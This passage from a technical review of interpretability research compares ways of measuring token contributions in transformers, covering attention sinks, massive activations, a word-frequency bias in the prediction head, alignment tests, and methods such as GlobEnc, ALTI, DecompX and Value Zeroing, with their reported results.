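| Pythia-6.9B | Yes | 11.81 | 6.81 | 58.19 |

Ohashi and colleagues concluded that the sink serves as a substitute bias in models whose attention has none. Mistral and Llama-2 fit this well, but Qwen3 also has no attention bias, and there the average did more harm than deletion. The results were more consistent when the researchers intervened only in the middle layers. The average then did less harm than deletion in all five models, and no measurable harm in the three without a bias. Qwen3's poor fit comes almost entirely from its early layers.

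*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) likewise describes the sink's contribution as a shared bias, and warns that a short value vector is not necessarily redundant. Sinks may also differ from one another. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions.

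The central observation of 2020, that the tokens with the largest weights tend to have short vectors and so contribute less than their weights suggest, therefore holds in these newer models. The stronger reading, that attention to these tokens collects almost nothing, needs revising because a sink can add a modest, steady vector that the model relies on. None of these papers tests whether frequent words in general still have short vectors. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and are small by the standards of late 2026, so the evidence doesn't cover the strongest current systems.

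### Why the first token?

Sinks often coincide with massive activations, a few extremely large values in a token's vector between layers. These large values make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers with less precision. In March 2026, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues published *Attention SinkおよびMassive Activationの発生機序の分解*, again with Kobayashi as last author. It separates three possible causes of both phenomena in two Llama models: the special start token, the position number, and the fact that the first token can attend only to itself.

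The position number made little difference. The start token mattered in Llama-3.2-3B, where it attracted attention from the first layer even after the researchers moved it into the middle of the text. Its key was about a quarter as long as the average key but pointed in a similar direction to the average query, so its direction explains the large attention weight. Forcing another token to attend only to itself also created a sink and massive activations at that token.

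The follow-up in September, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* by Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), extended the last experiment to five models. They forced the 16th token to attend only to itself and counted the heads in which it then received an average weight above 0.3. The share of such heads rose from almost nothing to 84 percent in Llama-2-7B, 74 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, 51 percent in Qwen2-7B and 47 percent in Pythia-1B. In Mistral-7B it rose only from 4 to 15 percent.

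Kiya and colleagues think the cause is that such a token's attention output contains one value vector instead of a mixture. They tested this with texts that repeat one token, so every value vector is the same even when attention spreads out. Massive activations appeared while the values were identical and subsided after a different token, but the pattern was consistent in only three of the five models. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes separate experiments that point to the spread of values within the attention output. Increasing that spread created a sink, but lengthening the token's vector did not.

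None of this explains what sinks are for. Ran-Milo proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink must form when a model performs a simple task that requires it to ignore its input until a trigger appears. Attention weights must add up to 1, so the model has to put weight somewhere even while it ignores the input. Developers have since moved towards attention that doesn't need sinks, as Kobayashi and colleagues had suggested in 2020. OpenAI's gpt-oss models include a learned bias in the step that computes the weights, and the Qwen team has added gates to attention. According to Kiya and colleagues, these changes reduce sinks and massive activations but do not eliminate them.

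### Long vectors that don't affect the prediction

BERT's last layer updates every token's vector, but the model predicts a masked word only from the vector at the mask. In that layer, a contribution to any other token's vector has no effect on the prediction, however large its norm.

Ohashi and colleagues' deletion experiments show that a vector's length can be a poor guide to its effect. In Pythia, as in the other models, the sink's vector was 0.2 to 0.5 times as long as the sum of the other tokens' vectors in most layers. Deleting it from the middle 40 percent of layers raised perplexity by 93.19, while deleting it from the last 30 percent raised perplexity by 0.38.

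## Tests by annotation, intervention and rival measures

Researchers can use translation to check whether the tokens with the largest norms are the ones that matter, because people can mark which source word each translated word comes from.

### Word alignment in translation

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times from different random starting points. Its encoder reads the German sentence, and its decoder writes the English translation word by word while attending to the encoder's vectors. The researchers fed the decoder the correct translation and, for each English word, picked the German word with either the largest attention weight or the largest norm. They scored the resulting pairs against human annotations by alignment error rate, where 0 means perfect agreement.

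At each step, the decoder receives one English word and predicts the next. When it receives "a" and is about to write "student", its earlier layers tend to attend to "ein" ("a") and its later layers to "Schüler" ("student"). The researchers therefore scored the alignments in two ways. "Alignment with input" pairs the chosen German word with "a", and "alignment with output" pairs it with "student". The table gives average error rates in percent:

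| Method | Alignment with input | Alignment with output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| Norms, average over layers | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| Weights, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Norms, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Norms, layer with the largest norms | 25.0 | 83.0 |

For comparison, the dedicated alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ have error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Norms do better than weights largely because the decoder puts a lot of weight on the end-of-sentence token, whose transformed vector is short, like that of [SEP] in BERT. The gap widened when the researchers repeated the experiment with eight heads per layer instead of four, which gave error rates of 26.3 for norms and 38.7 for weights. The results from norms also varied less between training runs.

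Finding the best layer normally requires the annotations, but with input alignment the best layer was also the one with the largest norms, so a user could have found it without them. The 83.0 in the other column, which Kobayashi and colleagues left unexplained, seems to contradict this. Norms don't depend on the scoring method, however, so both figures must come from the same layer. A layer that aligns the word the decoder has just received will usually misalign the next word. Large norms can therefore indicate which layer is important but not what it does.

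Choosing a single head by its norms is riskier. The head with the largest norms had an error rate between 23.6 and 25.7 in four of the five training runs and 77.5 in the other.

Agreement with annotators makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. A model could translate "Schüler" correctly with help from words that no annotator would link to "student".

### Deleting a bias in the prediction head

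Changing a model and observing its output is a more direct test of what a component does. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) tested the last component of BERT and GPT-2 this way, without using norms.

GPT-2's prediction head normalizes the final vector, which includes adding a learned bias b. It then scores each word by taking the inner product of the result with the word's output embedding w, a vector that represents the word. The bias therefore adds the same amount, b · w, to a word's score in every context. If b · w is 2 points higher for "the" than for "thesis", the bias multiplies the probability of "the" relative to "thesis" by about 7.4.

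The researchers ran the models on 5,000 web texts with and without this bias and averaged the predictions. They measured how far the average was from the word frequencies in the training data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. They also calculated the rank correlation between b · w and word frequency:

| Model | Divergence with bias | Divergence without bias | Correlation with frequency |
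|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| BERT-base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

Without the bias, the models gave rare words more probability and frequent words less. The correlations show that the bias vector points in a direction that encodes word frequency in the output embeddings. In GPT-2 xl, the bias still orders words largely by frequency, but deleting it makes little difference, so other parts of the model must account for most of the match between its predictions and word frequency.

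BERT also has a final bias with a separate number for every word. Deleting it raised the divergence only to 0.23 in both model sizes, even though this bias seems the obvious place to store word frequencies.

Fine-tuning changed what the bias encodes. After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers, the bias's correlation with word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Its correlation with word frequencies in the original training data fell only from 0.78 to 0.73.

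The researchers also argued that the vectors don't contain this frequency information before the head adds the bias. In BERT-base, the average absolute cosine between those vectors and the bias was only 0.08. This is weak evidence, because a cosine ignores length. A vector ten times as long as the bias, with a cosine of 0.08, has a component along the frequency direction that is 80 percent as long as the bias.

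#### More varied text

Kobayashi and colleagues also tried weakening the bias instead of deleting it, multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 while GPT-2 generated text. They sampled only from the most likely words that together had 90 percent of the probability. With a multiplier of 0.7, GPT-2 xl's diversity score, based on the share of distinct word sequences, rose from 0.47 to 0.49. MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing on which 1 is best, rose from 0.90 to 0.92, and perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 11.5.

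The researchers found these small gains by trying several settings, and the gains depend on the sampling method. When GPT-2 xl sampled from its whole vocabulary, halving the bias lowered MAUVE from 0.82 to 0.61. In GPT-2 small, a setting of 0.6 raised diversity from 0.49 to 0.59 but lowered MAUVE from 0.85 to 0.18. Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that larger models better predict when a rare word fits the context, so making rare words more likely does less harm.

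They compared the bias to logit adjustment, a technique for classifiers whose training data contain far more examples of some classes than others. The technique adds a term for class frequency to the scores during training and omits it afterwards, which helps rare classes. Weakening GPT-2's bias after training has a similar effect. But the developer sets the frequency term in logit adjustment, while GPT-2 learns its bias along with its other parameters. They didn't test whether the two lead to the same solution.

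The study covers only the head's biases, not its weights, and only in BERT and GPT-2. The result can't apply directly to models such as Llama, whose normalization has no learned bias.

### Two layer normalizations that counteract each other

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) built on Kobayashi's decomposition in *GlobEnc*, but objected that the 2021 version stops at the attention block. Their measure, also called GlobEnc, adds the layer normalization that follows the feed-forward network, but leaves out most of the network's effect. They combined the layers by multiplying the layers' attention maps, as attention rollout does.

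They tested each addition on versions of BERT fine-tuned for three classification tasks. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores for the input tokens and the size of the gradient times the input:

| Included in the analysis | Film reviews | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
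| Norms and residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus normalization after attention | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus normalization after the feed-forward network | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding only the first normalization removed the agreement with gradients, and adding the second restored it. Modarressi and colleagues traced this to a few dimensions with extreme learned scales. Where one normalization has an unusually large scale, the other tends to have an unusually small one. An analysis that stops between them therefore measures vectors with a distortion that the rest of the layer largely corrects. This is a serious problem for using the 2021 analysis to rank tokens. However, the comparison uses gradients as the standard, and agreement with gradients doesn't prove that a ranking is faithful.

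### Distance instead of length

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, made two objections to the norm itself. It ignores direction, and a few dimensions with very large values can dominate it. Their measure, ALTI, uses the distance between a token's contribution and the output of the attention block. If y is the output and T_j is token j's part of it, the token's score is

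max(0, ||y||₁ − ||y − T_j||₁)

where ||·||₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's elements without squaring them. ALTI then divides each score by the total.

In the earlier worked example of a single attention head, this rule gives the separator, the word and the token itself about 9, 67 and 25 percent, compared with 8, 54 and 38 percent by norm. The rule fails when contributions largely cancel. For example, if (3, 0) and (−2, 0) add up to an output of (1, 0), the distance from each part to the output is greater than the output's length, so both parts score 0 and the scores can't be converted to percentages.

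Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting the tokens it ranked highest and measuring the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall suggests a better ranking. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the average fall in BERT was 0.317 for ALTI and 0.134 for the 2021 norms, with both combined across layers by rollout. A version of ALTI that used Euclidean distance scored 0.300, so most of the improvement came from measuring distance instead of vector length, and little came from using a non-Euclidean distance.

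GlobEnc scored 0.174 in the same test. Ferrando and colleagues also added the second layer normalization to ALTI and found a negligible effect. This is compatible with GlobEnc's results, since a distance-based measure may not need the correction even though a norm-based one does.

### Carrying the vectors to the prediction

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each contribution in every layer to a single number, then multiply these numbers across layers, a method called rollout. The reduction discards information that later layers use. Suppose two tokens contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer uses only the first element. Rollout gives each token half the credit, although only the first token affects the result.

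DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead passes each input token's vector through every layer and then through the classifier on top. The method doesn't need norms. It gives each token a positive or negative share of each class's score, and the shares add up to that score.

Modarressi and colleagues compared it with earlier methods by masking the tokens that each method ranked highest in BERT. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the predicted class:

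| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Question answering (QNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

In a related test on SST-2, keeping only the 10 percent of tokens that DecompX ranked highest lowered BERT's accuracy by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89 percent. With the next best vector-based method, the drop was 7.34 points.

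DecompX's lead probably comes partly from its signed scores. They distinguish words that support the predicted class from words that count against it, and masking only supporting words lowers the probability faster. GlobEnc and ALTI can't make this distinction. Integrated gradients can, but Modarressi and colleagues converted its results to norms, which removed the signs. When they replaced the classifier step in DecompX with norms of the final vectors, its results dropped sharply, by more than when they left out the feed-forward networks. DecompX still did better than GlobEnc without the classifier, so carrying the vectors forward also helps.

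### Removing a token's value

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) use Value Zeroing to test a token's contribution by removing it. They replace the token's value vector with zeros in a single layer, keep the attention weights fixed, and measure how much the direction of another token's output vector changes. This change reflects everything in the layer, including the feed-forward network. Like norm-based analysis, the method doesn't measure what would happen if attention moved to other tokens, because the weights stay fixed.

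The researchers tested the method on sentences where one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they hid "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". The cue is "pictures", and "Martha" is a distraction. BERT chose correctly 96 percent of the time before fine-tuning, so it must have been using the cues.

Raw attention weights assigned less importance to the cue words than random scores did. The 2020 norms did much better, and Value Zeroing did best. The 2021 extension, which also includes the residual connection and layer normalization, made it look as if BERT could not use the cues.

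That failure results partly from the scoring, which divides credit among all the tokens, including the hidden word's own position. The residual connection gives most of the credit to that position, so the cue's share must be small even if BERT relies on it. Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection intact and measures only what attention adds.

A second test avoids some of this difficulty. Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They compared these effects with each method's scores, combined across layers by rollout. In BERT before fine-tuning, the rank correlation was low for every method: 0.26 for Value Zeroing, 0.19 for the 2020 norms, 0.17 for ALTI, −0.01 for GlobEnc, −0.08 for the 2021 extension and −0.10 for raw weights. Modarressi and colleagues later criticized the experiment for relying on rollout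 and for using a simple measure of faithfulness.

Mohebbi and colleagues also objected to the context-mixing ratio because the vector in the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers. The objection limits the ratio's meaning but does not refute it, since the ratio measures only the new context added in each layer.

The 2020 norms and Value Zeroing also work on speech models. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) tested both measures on French words such as "livre" and "livres", which sound the same, so a model has to use a nearby word such as "les" to choose the spelling. Across 1,000 recordings that the models transcribed correctly, both measures gave largely plausible results, especially Value Zeroing. In models with only an encoder, the spoken cue contributed directly to the ambiguous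 word. In Whisper, which also has a decoder, the disambiguation happened mostly in the decoder, using the text already written.

### Which comparisons agree?

ALTI, DecompX and Value Zeroing each came first in a comparison by their own developers, but the tests differed, so the results don't establish a single best method. Findings that several teams reached are more reliable. The 2020 norms did better than raw weights in the tests of word alignment, agreement with gradients and grammatical cues. ALTI did better than GlobEnc in tests by ALTI's developers, in Mohebbi and colleagues' experiment, and on all four datasets in the DecompX paper, which was written by GlobEnc's developers.

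Deletion tests can mislead because a text with missing or masked words may be unlike anything in the model's training. A fall in confidence can therefore reflect the damage to the text as well as the importance of the words. Tests with a known answer, such as those using grammatical cues, partly avoid this problem. The 2025 study by Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues also had a known answer. Gradient-based methods did worse in its larger models, so rankings from BERT may no longer hold.

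### Value norms in larger models

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) applied essentially the 2020 measure to 67 open models with up to 117 billion parameters, far more than BERT has. They averaged each token's contributions over all the positions that could attend to it.

When the norm-based results were summed over heads, the tokens in a document ranked similarly across models by how much attention they received. The average rank correlation between one model and the consensus of the others was 0.87, compared with 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document. Attention weights alone gave similar agreement, so this result doesn't depend on the norms.

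The norms made more difference when Maiorca and colleagues compared the measure with the Jacobian, the full set of gradients of the model's output scores with respect to its input vectors. In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.635 with norms and 0.534 without them. They also found little systematic cancellation between contributions from different heads. In four fully trained models, the combined effect of the heads was at most 17 percent smaller than it would be if their contributions were at right angles.

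The practical application is saving memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this cache becomes very large in long texts. Discarding some of the stored tokens makes it smaller, but requires deciding how many each head may keep. Maiorca and colleagues found that each head's share of the total was nearly the same from one set of documents to another, with a correlation of 0.99, so they could set each head's limit once per model, using ordinary training text. Combined with a simple score for choosing the tokens, these fixed limits were competitive with methods that recalculate them for every document.
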